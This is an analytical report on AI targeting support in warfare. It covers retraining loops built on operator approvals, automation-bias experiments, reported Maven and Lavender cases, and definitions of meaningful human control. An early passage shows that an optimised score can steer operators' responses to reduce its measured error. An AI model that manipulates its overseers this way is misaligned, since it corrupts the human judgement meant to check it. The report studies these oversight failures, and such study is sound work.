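Here μ (mu) is the contribution of the evidence itself, θ (theta) is how far the software's score lies above 0.5, and ε (epsilon) is how strongly the score influences the operator. Let μ and ε both be 0.2. With a neutral score of 0.5, operators approve 70 percent of these nominations. Developers retrain the software, and its score rises to 0.70. The higher score raises approvals to 74 percent. The next version's score is therefore 0.74, which raises approvals to 74.8 percent. With further retraining, the score approaches 0.75, where it matches the approval rate and retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues call this performative stability.

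At that point the software predicts approvals as well as it can without manipulating them, and a developer who measured accuracy by agreement with operators would be pleased. But operators would not have given 5 of every 75 approvals without the score. These figures would be the same however many of the buildings held rockets.

A stable model may not have the smallest prediction error. If developers search directly for the score that minimises error after operators react to it, the formula gives a θ of 0.33, and the software predicts 83 percent approval while operators approve about 77 percent. The exaggerated score reduces the error because it makes operators respond more uniformly, which makes their responses easier to predict. The same distinction explains why the argument about presentations needs its stronger assumption. Ordinary retraining follows operators' responses and influences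 them only as a by-product, whereas a method that optimises over the responses it causes can gain by steering them.

Retraining doesn't always produce a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the model's influence is weak enough and its loss function, the formula that penalises prediction errors, is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl with one lowest point). If any of these conditions fails, successive versions may never converge. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that when influence is strong, a single stable model may not exist. But the paper proves that some methods of continuous updating reach a form of stability however people respond. Influence is presumably strongest when a rushed operator follows the score nearly every time.

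### An experiment with advised decisions

*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) comes closest to modelling the whole loop. In its framework, a company can't afford to find out the right answers, so it trains each model on decisions that people made with the previous model's help. Quality rises or falls depending on whether people improve on the model's advice. Suppose a model's solutions are worth 80 percent of the best possible result. If people who use it reach 88 percent, the next model learns to reach 88, and quality rises until people can no longer improve on the advice. If they reach only 75 percent, the next model learns to reach 75, and quality may continue to fall. Quality eventually stabilises in both cases, but a company that never finds out the right answers can't tell whether it has settled at a good level or a bad one.

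Sühr and colleagues studied how people behave using a puzzle with a known best answer. Participants chose from 18 items, each with a weight and a value, and tried to pack the most valuable load that stayed under a weight limit. Each of the 1,408 participants solved ten puzzles, with three minutes for each. Some worked alone, and others saw recommendations from one of six models, whose solutions were worth between 72 and 92 percent of the best possible load.

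People working alone under the same payment scheme reached 90.9 percent. People advised by the weakest model reached 89.4 percent, far above the advice they received. The small difference from working alone could have been due to chance. People advised by the strongest model reached 92.6 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from the advice. Sühr and colleagues infer that a loop starting anywhere in this range would probably climb to about 92 percent and stop there. In a separate test without advice, larger bonuses for good solutions made no difference.

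The result supports the optimistic view that people can improve a mediocre system. But the puzzle made this much easier than targeting would. The screen showed participants the value of both their own load and the recommended one, whereas an analyst looking at the warehouse has no display that shows the true value of rejecting it. Even with this help, some participants submitted worse solutions than the advice, and among those who departed from it, this became more likely as the models improved.

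Sühr and colleagues also estimated the effect of repeated retraining rather than testing it. They trained all six models on correct solutions, not on participants' answers, and drew a line through the results. They tested no model below 72 percent, so they can't rule out a downward spiral that starts with a very bad one.

### When the software decides where people look

Participants in the puzzle study saw every item they could pack. A recommender that hides most cases creates another problem. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses software that uses crime records to decide where to send patrols.

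Their model is an urn of red and black balls, which represent recorded crimes in two neighbourhoods. Each day the police draw a ball and send an officer to the neighbourhood it represents. They put the ball back and, if the officer finds a crime, add another of the same colour. She can't find crime in the neighbourhood she didn't visit, so only the visited neighbourhood can gain a ball. If she finds crime on 10 percent of visits to one neighbourhood and 11 percent of visits to the other, a fair division of patrols would be nearly equal, but Ensign and colleagues prove that essentially every patrol eventually goes to the second. If the two rates are identical, the division settles at a random value that depends on the initial records, and further patrols don't correct it.

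Residents' crime reports enter the records wherever the officer is. When these reports get half the weight, the paper's formula sends 53.6 percent of patrols to the neighbourhood with the 11 percent crime rate, which should get 52.4 percent. The reports therefore remove most of the distortion when crime rates are this close, but more of it remains when the rates differ more. Ensign and colleagues also used drug crime in Oakland, California, to simulate patrols split between the two busiest neighbourhoods. The busiest should have received 56.7 percent of these patrols, but it received all of them when the urn used only crimes that officers discovered. Adding residents' reports with equal weight reduced the error but did not remove it.

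A similar feedback loop is plausible in targeting, though nobody has shown it in practice. Nominations in one district could attract drones, which would find more suspicious vehicles and lead to more nominations, while a neighbouring district would yield few because few people were looking there. A system that learns from approvals could make larger errors than the policing model. Ensign and colleagues assume that officers record crimes at the true rate wherever they go, but a targeting system can count an approval as a find even if the approved warehouse was empty.

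Ensign and colleagues correct the data by discarding findings from each place in proportion to the patrols sent there. If 90 percent of patrols go to one of two neighbourhoods and 10 percent to the other, developers randomly drop 90 percent of the crimes officers find in the first and 10 percent of those they find in the second. In the simulations, the division of patrols then moved close to the correct one. This method requires knowing how often the software sent someone to look, so a targeting log would have to record what operators saw as well as what they decided.

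### When the loop corrects itself

Even a strong influence on the data doesn't have to ruin retraining. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. Watching time depends partly on the video's quality and partly on how prominently the platform displays it, which in turn depends on the prediction. In its simplest form, each round of retraining gives:

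new prediction = α × quality + β × old prediction

The coefficient α (alpha) is the strength of what Hardt calls the stable signal, the part that doesn't depend on the model, and β (beta) is the strength of the model's influence. If α is 0.1 and β is 0.9, each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, and after 22 rounds about a tenth of the original error is left. Hardt shows that developers can manage even a β above 1 by adding a suitable penalty for large predictions.

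The result has limits that matter for targeting. In general, retraining recovers the ranking of the videos but not their absolute scores, so a fixed threshold could still let through too many nominations or too few. Even the ranking can be wrong if the model's influence differs between kinds of case. This could easily happen if analysts defer to the software on radar images but rely on their own judgment for photographs. The proof also requires a nonzero stable signal and data that still includes every relevant kind of case.

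The stable signal in operators' approvals is what they would have decided without the software's influence. Retraining with those approvals as labels can recover that judgement, including any mistakes the operators share. If operators approve whatever appears on the screen, their approvals contain no independent judgement to recover.

For approvals and rejections to remain informative, some operators have to check files independently and thoroughly, however few errors they have found lately. In the example of 1,000 nominations, a full check of 100 randomly chosen files would find about 8 errors if the software hadn't improved and about 2 if it had. The sample can therefore show whether the software has improved, which the overall override rate of 2 percent can't. It would still miss the fifth of errors that, in the example, fool even a careful operator.

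Independent labels also have to make up enough of the training data. Hardt calculates how fast an initial error shrinks in language models trained partly on text from earlier versions. If a tenth of each round's data is independent and developers train only on the latest round's data, the error halves in about seven rounds. If they also keep all the older data, each further halving takes roughly a thousand times as many rounds as had already passed. With no independent data, the error never shrinks. An armed force that added a few verified cases to a large archive of unchecked approvals might wait a very long time for an improvement.

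Outcome checks can correct mistakes that all the operators share, provided the evidence comes from outside the system. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, an opinion essay for the US National Defense University, worry that armed forces see the effects of a decision through the same data systems that informed it, so commanders infer the outcome instead of observing it. For instance, if a building collapses and the database already lists it as a rocket store, damage-assessment software might record that a rocket store was destroyed. The essay contains no measurements, but the weakness it describes would stop an outcome check from working. Some outcomes are also much easier to see than others. Singh and colleagues note that medical records capture deaths and hospital admissions far better than a slow loss of health.

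Genuine outcomes can also mislead developers. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) study risk scores that already guide treatment. A hospital's software might correctly flag a patient as high-risk, so doctors treat her and she recovers. If developers retrain the model on her recovery without accounting for the treatment, it learns to rate similar patients as low-risk. Liley and colleagues show that this can worsen performance even when the method of fitting the model improves. Similarly, targeting software might correctly flag a depot, but fighters empty it because they notice the extra drones overhead. When troops later find nothing, developers record a false alarm, although the flag was correct when the software raised it.

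Visible errors can also limit the software's influence on operators. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) covers models in which inaccurate predictions reduce people's trust in a system, which changes how strongly it influences them. Operators who learn that a building labelled a rocket store last week was a bakery will probably check the next such label more carefully. But this works only if somebody discovers the error and tells them.

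Finally, operators need to see some of what the software has learned to leave out. Singh and colleagues recommend occasionally showing low-scored recommendations, and monitoring both what the system still recommends and what it has stopped recommending. Reweighting the existing data isn't enough, because there is nothing to reweight for a kind of nomination with no recent records. The review doesn't require a strike, since an analyst can examine a file and record her judgement without sending the file any further. If one in fifty hidden nominations is a real target and analysts review 20 of them a month, they will come across only one every two or three months on average.

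## Evidence on how people respond to machine advice about targets

The more readily people defer to the software that advises them, the less independent judgement their approvals contain. Researchers have tested how people respond to such advice in simulated targeting tasks, and journalists have collected accounts of how people used Maven and Lavender. None of this evidence tests a targeting system that learns from its operators' decisions. In the experiments, the advice didn't adapt to the people who received it, and the journalists' accounts don't establish whether the software was learning from the staff who used it.

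### Cadets identify aircraft

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They describe the results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or under, had some university education and had taken the same test.

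Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's. They could tell by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, each participant identified ten aircraft under time limits of 7 or 10 seconds. The first five timed rounds were easier. In the hardest rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden, so nobody could be sure of the answer.

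After participants gave a first answer, a "team member" offered a recommendation. The instructions described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained for the task (high confidence) or still in testing (low confidence). The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep or change their answer. In roughly one round in nine, they received no advice and their first answer stood.

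| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after advice, from the paper's summary tables | 14% | 23% |
| Changed answer after advice, from the paper's text | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of easier rounds where that advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

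Kahn and colleagues don't explain why the two sets of rates for changed answers differ. In both sets, the cadets changed their answers roughly 40 percent less often than the public did.

The breakdown by type of adviser uses the lower set. Cadets changed 8.5 percent of their answers when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. They changed almost the same share for an AI adviser (6.5 percent) as for a human one (6.1 percent). Among the public, the rate varied little, from 11.1 to 12.1 percent, however the adviser was described.

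Kahn and colleagues take this to show that cadets adjust their trust to signals of reliability, as their training encourages. In this experiment, the "well-tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one, so although trusting a tested adviser more is sensible in ordinary life, the cadets were responding to a description unrelated to the accuracy of the advice. The experiment doesn't show whether they would notice a real change in reliability. This matters for software that retrains, because a description such as "extensively tested" may refer to a version no longer in use.

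### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues counted only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the picture against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 20 of 516 such rounds, and the public did so in 143 of 1,592. The rates in the last row of the table are about twice as high because they exclude rounds in which the AI was right and couldn't mislead anyone. They are also adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. Their 95 percent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public, so the difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

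Even the higher rates probably understate how strongly wrong advice influences people, because some participants seem to have given the same wrong answer before the AI did and so had nothing to change.

A similar problem affects the paper's figures for algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent, and conclude that both groups discounted correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. They say they kept only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the cadets received AI advice in 44 percent of 2,360 rounds, and about 519 of those, or half, were easier rounds. The 516 cadet rounds in the analysis therefore appear to be all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the cadet and the AI agreed.

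If the AI was right in half of the 516 rounds, it gave correct advice in 258, and the paper counts 229 of those as rejections of that advice. Cadets who scored 77 percent in practice would have given the right answer unaided in many of those rounds. A cadet who says "enemy", hears the AI say "enemy" and keeps her answer has not rejected its advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the machine. The experiment therefore gives useful evidence on automation bias but very little on how common algorithm aversion is.

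Algorithm aversion can still have terrible consequences. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, in 1988. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

The case also shows the risk of treating every override as a correction. Software that learned only from the crew's decision would have given less weight to a similar identification the next time, even though this one was correct.

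### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' results, though they say they can't prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets the basics of AI and how to work with it. The cadets were also more wary of AI than the public. Among cadets, those who disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans outnumbered those who agreed by 6.9 percentage points. Among the public, those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 points.

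The two groups differed in other ways too. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when many more people had used AI tools. The cadets were 72 percent male, against 43 percent of the public. The cadets were also much better at the task. The public got only 52 percent right in practice, against the 50 percent expected from guessing between two possible answers. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so some of the public's readiness to switch may have been reasonable.

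The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, which partly answers this objection. But knowledge of AI didn't predict who followed wrong advice, and that counts against the idea that the cadets did better because they understood the technology.

The cadets may simply have been more reluctant than the public to change their minds, since they switched less often for every type of adviser, including human analysts. That reluctance helps when the advice is no better than a coin toss, as it was here. But if a cadet who is right 77 percent of the time works with software that is right 95 percent of the time, the same reluctance will lead her to more wrong answers. The cadets' response to the confidence label is the best evidence that they were doing more than standing by their first answer.

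The public sample came from an earlier study, published by Horowitz and Kahn in 2024, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries took the test. In the full sample, people were more likely to switch when the adviser was supposedly well tested, but this effect disappeared in the younger group used for the comparison with cadets. Reliance also varied with experience of AI, in a pattern that Horowitz and Kahn compared to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the study's quiz questions about AI correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets. Knowledge seemed to matter in the larger study but had no measurable effect in the direct comparison with cadets.

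The participants were also cadets, not yet officers, who made ten decisions in a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, for a tiny amount of course credit. Kahn and colleagues call for similar tests on sergeants, mid-career officers and members of other services. The study also didn't test errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Every participant saw every aircraft, whereas an analyst never sees nominations that fall below the recommender's threshold.

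### When people can't check the advice

Colin Holbrook and colleagues found much heavier reliance on machine advice in two experiments on simulated drone strikes, published in 2024. Participants saw a quick series of aerial images marked as enemy or civilian, then saw one again without its mark and had to remember which it was. A robot then gave its advice, and participants could revise their answer before deciding whether to fire. The advice was random, but participants usually reversed their decision when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell substantially.

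Part of the contrast with the cadets comes from how the researchers counted. Holbrook's team measured how people responded when the robot disagreed with them. In the aircraft test, random advice would contradict a participant's first answer about half the time. If nearly all changes were towards the advice, the rates in the paper's summary tables imply that cadets changed their answers in about 28 percent of disagreements and the public in about 46 percent. These are rough estimates, but the public's rate is not far from a majority.

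The tasks also differed in whether participants could check the machine's advice, which matters for targeting. In the easier aircraft rounds, a doubtful participant could look again at the wings and tail. In the drone task, the image with the mark was gone, so the robot's opinion was the only new information. An analyst with the raw video of the warehouse yard is closer to the aircraft participants, because she can check a nomination before accepting or rejecting it. A commander who receives a one-page summary and a score can also reject the nomination, but is closer to the drone participants because he can't check it against the video.

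This fits a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite. It found that the most effective designs against automation bias make people think critically about the machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations are less dependable. Those that are very simple or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

### Advice over many rounds

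Ten rounds are too few to show what happens as an operator gets used to a system. A 2016 research review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Successful retraining could therefore make operators less watchful.

Better software can still be worth having. In the earlier example, it cut wrong approvals from 20 to 5 per 1,000 nominations, but that assumed operators still caught 80 percent of the remaining 25 errors. If the improvement makes them so trusting that they catch only 20 percent, wrong approvals stay at 20. The review shows which way vigilance changes, but how much it changes in targeting is unknown.

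Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot came closer to testing a feedback loop in experiments published in 2024. They first asked people whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad on average. The answers leaned slightly towards "sad", and an algorithm trained on them leaned that way much more strongly. New participants then judged faces themselves, saw the algorithm's answer and could change their own. Over many rounds, even the answers they gave before seeing the algorithm's shifted towards "sad". Working with other people did not shift participants' answers as much, and participants often didn't realise how far the algorithm had influenced them.

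The shift in first answers is the most worrying finding for anyone relying on independent checks. A common safeguard is to have the analyst record her own view before the software shows its score. If months with the software have already changed what looks suspicious to her, that view will contain some of the software's bias. The effect can also be beneficial. Glickman and Sharot found that people who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate.

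The algorithm in the face-judging experiment learned from one group of people and then influenced another. It didn't retrain on the second group's answers, so the experiment covers only one cycle of the feedback loop. The packing-puzzle study by Sühr and colleagues didn't test repeated retraining either. Judging faces for a few dozen rounds also differs greatly from targeting, where analysts have training, colleagues and several sources of evidence.

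The aircraft test could be adapted to fill this gap. One group of officers would receive advice from a fixed model, and another would receive advice from a model retrained every week on that group's answers. Both models would start with the same error rate, and the researchers would know the right answers but keep them from the models. Occasional rounds without advice would show whether the officers' own judgement was changing. Both groups would check the advice less over time, so if the second group made more errors than the first, the difference would be due to the retraining.

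### "Accept, accept, accept"

The best-known account of reliance on Maven comes from an army artillery targeter who spoke to the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports that he was sceptical at first but came round to the system, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen. He could see little about why the system had flagged them.

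This sounds like automation bias, but we can't establish that without knowing how often the targets he accepted were wrong, which the account omits. A man who starts out sceptical, checks a few hundred recommendations and finds them sound has good reason to speed up. It is also unclear whether his clicks approved strikes or only accepted potential targets for further work, which would be much less serious.

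Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) puts Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at roughly 60 percent, based on Defense Department data. At that rate, an operator who accepted every identification would accept about 40 wrong ones in every 100, and would be trusting the system far too much. But nothing shows that the figure applies to the version of Maven a given operator used or to the kind of target on the screen.

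The number of targets is also a concern. Manson says Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. Spending ten minutes on each of 5,000 targets would take 833 hours a day, or about 70 people working twelve-hour shifts. The military may well review only a fraction of these targets in detail. Manson thinks the process now moves so fast that the ability to verify or cross-check is eroding.

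Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in spring 2026 that "we follow the law and humans make decisions," as Lyngaas (2026) reported in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. Hegseth was describing who has the authority to decide. His statement can be true of every strike without contradicting the targeter's account of how much he knew when he clicked.

On the first day of the war in Iran, an American missile hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target, and whether a person had checked. Sources briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that the coordinates came from outdated intelligence that didn't show the school. Former officials told Semafor that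 humans were to blame for supplying Maven with old data. If so, the staff trusted an outdated database entry, not a faulty model prediction, and measures aimed only at trust in algorithms would not prevent such an error. In the aircraft experiment, too, people treated advice from a human and from an AI almost alike.

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a human rights body of the US House of Representatives, took up these questions in its hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The five listed witnesses included staff of Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, and none appeared on behalf of the armed forces or a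 contractor. Their warnings are informed opinion and show that the concern has reached Congress, but they don't include the missing error rates.

### Twenty seconds for a name

One of the intelligence officers who described the 20-second checks of Lavender's targets to +972 and Local Call said he did dozens a day.

If his figures are right, even 90 checks of 20 seconds would take only half an hour, so a shortage of time may not explain why the checks were so short. He may have had other work, but another source gave a different reason. That officer said a full investigation of a junior militant wasn't worth the manpower, so users accepted the software's margin of error. By then, staff had reportedly checked a sample of Lavender's results and found them 90 percent accurate, and the military had approved the system for wide use on that basis.

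The Israeli military rejects this account. Its stated procedure requires an analyst to examine each suggestion independently. Some outside researchers also doubt the reports about timing. In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues call the early claim that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike "likely incorrect". They cite a December 2024 Washington Post investigation and argue that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept under Israel's rules of engagement.

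The footnote gives no measurements of how long checks took, so it doesn't settle the dispute. Its explanation and the officer's account could both be true. Commanders can decide that 90 percent is good enough for low-ranking targets, and staff who know this have little reason to look for the other 10 percent.

But the explanation changes what the short checks are evidence of. An officer who knows the error rate and follows an order to accept it isn't showing automation bias, because he hasn't misjudged the machine, even if the order is indefensible. Kahn and colleagues make this distinction in their conclusion, attributing harm from such procedures to senior military decisions rather than operator bias. Training like West Point's might help an officer who trusts the software too much, but it would do little for one whose superiors have already decided how many mistakes to tolerate. His approvals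 would be equally uninformative for retraining the software.

### Civilian deaths after Maven arrived in Somalia

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) uses strike records kept by Airwars, an organisation that monitors civilian harm, to examine whether reliance on software leads to more civilian deaths, a question that interviews with operators can't answer.

He begins with a case from Manson's book about Project Maven, the programme behind the current platform. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in 2019, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat, who says they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

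According to Barakat, the machine correctly detected a vehicle on the road, and the mistake was to treat it as hostile. The case shows that a machine's alert can lead to an attack on people whom nobody would otherwise have noticed. It doesn't show how much weight the commander gave the alert or what else he knew.

The wider analysis concerns Somalia, where Manson says Maven's computer vision arrived in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes the version published by The Intercept, gives the figures for the two years before and after.

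| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came with the rise in strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect the higher toll per strike. The increase in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is less certain. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine strikes, and with numbers this small, chance alone could produce a difference between one in seven and slightly more than one in five.

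Software could have contributed to both changes, by finding more targets and by finding worse ones. But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules for strikes there. Strikes had previously had to meet a standard of near certainty. Looser rules would probably have led to more strikes and more deaths per strike even if nobody had used AI, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate the two causes. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed, and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across a large enough number of cases, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

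The figures count against the claim, often made by supporters of military AI, that it makes targeting more precise and so protects civilians. Shabibi finds no evidence of this in Somalia, where recorded harm rose both in total and per strike. Harm might have risen further without Maven, but the public record contains no evidence that the software saved lives there.

The analysis contains even less evidence about learning from operators. The models used in Somalia were first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country, which is different from training on what analysts later accepted or rejected. To find out whether Maven affected civilian harm, researchers would need to identify the strikes it contributed to and compare them with other strikes under the same rules. To find out whether retraining affected civilian harm, they would also need the date of each new version and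 the operators' decisions before and after it.

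## What meaningful human control requires

In every account of Maven and Lavender, even the most critical, a person approves the target. The dispute is about whether that approval gives the person control in any useful sense. The debate about meaningful human control, which began in 2013 and has mostly concerned autonomous weapons, is about the same question. States have never agreed on a definition of the term. The published definitions overlap considerably, but some kinds of targeting software would meet some definitions but not others.

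### From a button to a list of conditions

In March 2013 the British government told Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Its military doctrine was looser. A 2011 Ministry of Defence note said it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and that this would be legal if the software could properly assess the principles of the law of war.

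Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by a British group that campaigns on weapons law, pointed out that somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so a promise of human control alone rules out almost nothing. The group added the word "meaningful" and listed three requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the likely effects and why any particular object has come up as a target. The operator must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

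These requirements apply to each individual attack. One attack may include several objects, but Article 36 holds that control stops being meaningful when a system carries out several attacks that each need their own timely consideration.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from how people use existing weapons. They found three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful; and designers, testers and trainers have made sure that people can control the weapon effectively. In a statement a month later, their think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2015), called these ideas important for understanding current practice but took no position on whether states should adopt meaningful human control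 as a standard.

Roff and Moyes wrote *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016) for delegates to the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. They begin with two premises they expect most people to accept: a machine shouldn't apply force without any human control, and a person who presses a "fire" button on a computer's cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", isn't really in control. The paper is about weapons, but the second premise also describes a passive operator of a decision-support system quite well.

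They then list four conditions: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human action with a chance to intervene; and accountability. Transparency means that people can, if necessary, question the system about the reasoning behind its output. "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the possible harm.

In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) compares several such lists, including one from 2014 by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a non-governmental group. The table sorts four of these lists by what they require.

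| Version | Information | Time | Understanding of the system | Stopping or changing an attack | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36, 2013 | Context, aims, effects, reason for choosing the target | Timely consideration of each attack | No separate condition | No separate condition | Required |
| ICRAC, 2014 | Full awareness of the target area | Enough to deliberate on the target and likely harm | No separate condition | Rapid means of suspending or aborting | No separate condition |
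| Horowitz and Scharre, 2015 | Enough to ensure that the action is lawful | No separate condition | Through testing and training | No separate condition | An expected result of the other conditions |
| Roff and Moyes, 2016 | Aims, technology and context | Action while the information is still relevant | Predictable, reliable, transparent technology | Timely intervention by a person, process or other system | Required |

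Researchers working with NATO treat control as a matter of degree, whereas lists like these make it look like something an operator either has or lacks. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, describe six dimensions: freedom of choice, the ability to change the system's behaviour, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. An operator can have plenty of time but very little understanding. They also explain a newer term from the UN talks, "nominal human control", for arrangements that include a person mainly to satisfy a policy but give that person little or no influence.

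### Tracking and tracing

Such lists don't explain why their conditions amount to control. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an explanation based on a theory of moral responsibility. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, summarises its central idea, guidance control. A person has guidance control over an action if she can reason her way to the decision, can change course for ethical reasons, and makes up her own mind without coercion or manipulation. In Devitt's example, an expert archer who senses the wind and waits for a lull has meaningful control over her shot, while a novice who shoots rashly doesn't, however much he wants to hit the bullseye.

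Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derive two conditions from this. One, tracking, requires a system to respond demonstrably to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. These can include plain facts, such as whether an object is a tank. One test is whether the outcome would change if a reason changed. Suppose families take shelter in the warehouse this afternoon. A sensor, an analyst or a commander should detect them, and the strike should become less likely. If the nomination goes through exactly as before, the process doesn't track that reason, no matter how many people approved it.

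Tracing requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of the system. That person knows what the software can do and what harm its mistakes would cause, and accepts that others may hold them responsible. If the officer who approved the warehouse as a target didn't know that the detector confuses crane trucks with launchers, his name in a log doesn't show that anyone understood the risk.

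A process can meet one condition without the other. Software might reliably drop nominations when civilians appear, without anyone in the unit knowing how or being answerable for a failure. That process tracks an important reason, but its behaviour can't be traced to anyone. If a commander knows exactly how crude her software is and uses it anyway, the process satisfies tracing but not tracking, because the software doesn't respond to reasons that matter.

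Wood (2026), a philosopher who defends some uses of autonomous weapons, thinks tracking is too strict a requirement. In his example, a thermostat keeps an office at 72°F even though a colleague with a medical condition is coming and needs it warmer. The thermostat can't respond to that reason, but it is still under its owner's control, and the owner is at fault for forgetting. Wood also argues that international law doesn't require weapons to respond to reasons, because people have to do that.

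This is convincing for a device considered alone, but much less so when "system" includes the people and procedures around the software. In decision support, the operator is the part of that system that is supposed to remember the colleague.

### Control without judgement

The United States avoids the word "control". Since 2012, Pentagon directive 3000.09 has required weapons to be designed so that their users can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) reports that American officials consider "control" misleading and too restrictive because it can suggest that a weapon needs constant human input.

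The US delegation in Geneva defended this choice with the example of an operator who might have meaningful control over every aspect of a weapon system but only presses a button by reflex to approve the strikes it recommends. The delegation said such an operator exercises "little, if any, judgment". It added that people can also exercise judgement through automation.

The example is a good argument against any rule that only requires a person to press the button, but not against the campaigners' standard. Article 36 said in a 2015 briefing that control must be more than pressing a button when a computer prompts it, and Roff and Moyes take the same view. Both sides object to an operator who approves strikes by reflex, and they disagree only about what to call the control he lacks.

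The US and Article 36 formulations differ on automation. DiNapoli quotes a defence of C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells and can fire without an operator's approval. The argument is that the weapon applies the judgement of the engineers who analysed the data and wrote the code, so humans still make the targeting decision. That reasoning is compatible with the US formulation but not with Article 36's, because the engineers know nothing about the particular attack.

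Firlej and Taeihagh call the two approaches direct and indirect control. Direct control is about how much a system depends on a person, for example whether an operator can override it. Indirect control is about how much people can trust the system's performance, which depends largely on design and testing. The directive emphasises testing but also includes some direct control, since a weapon that can't complete an engagement as the operator intended should stop or ask for further input.

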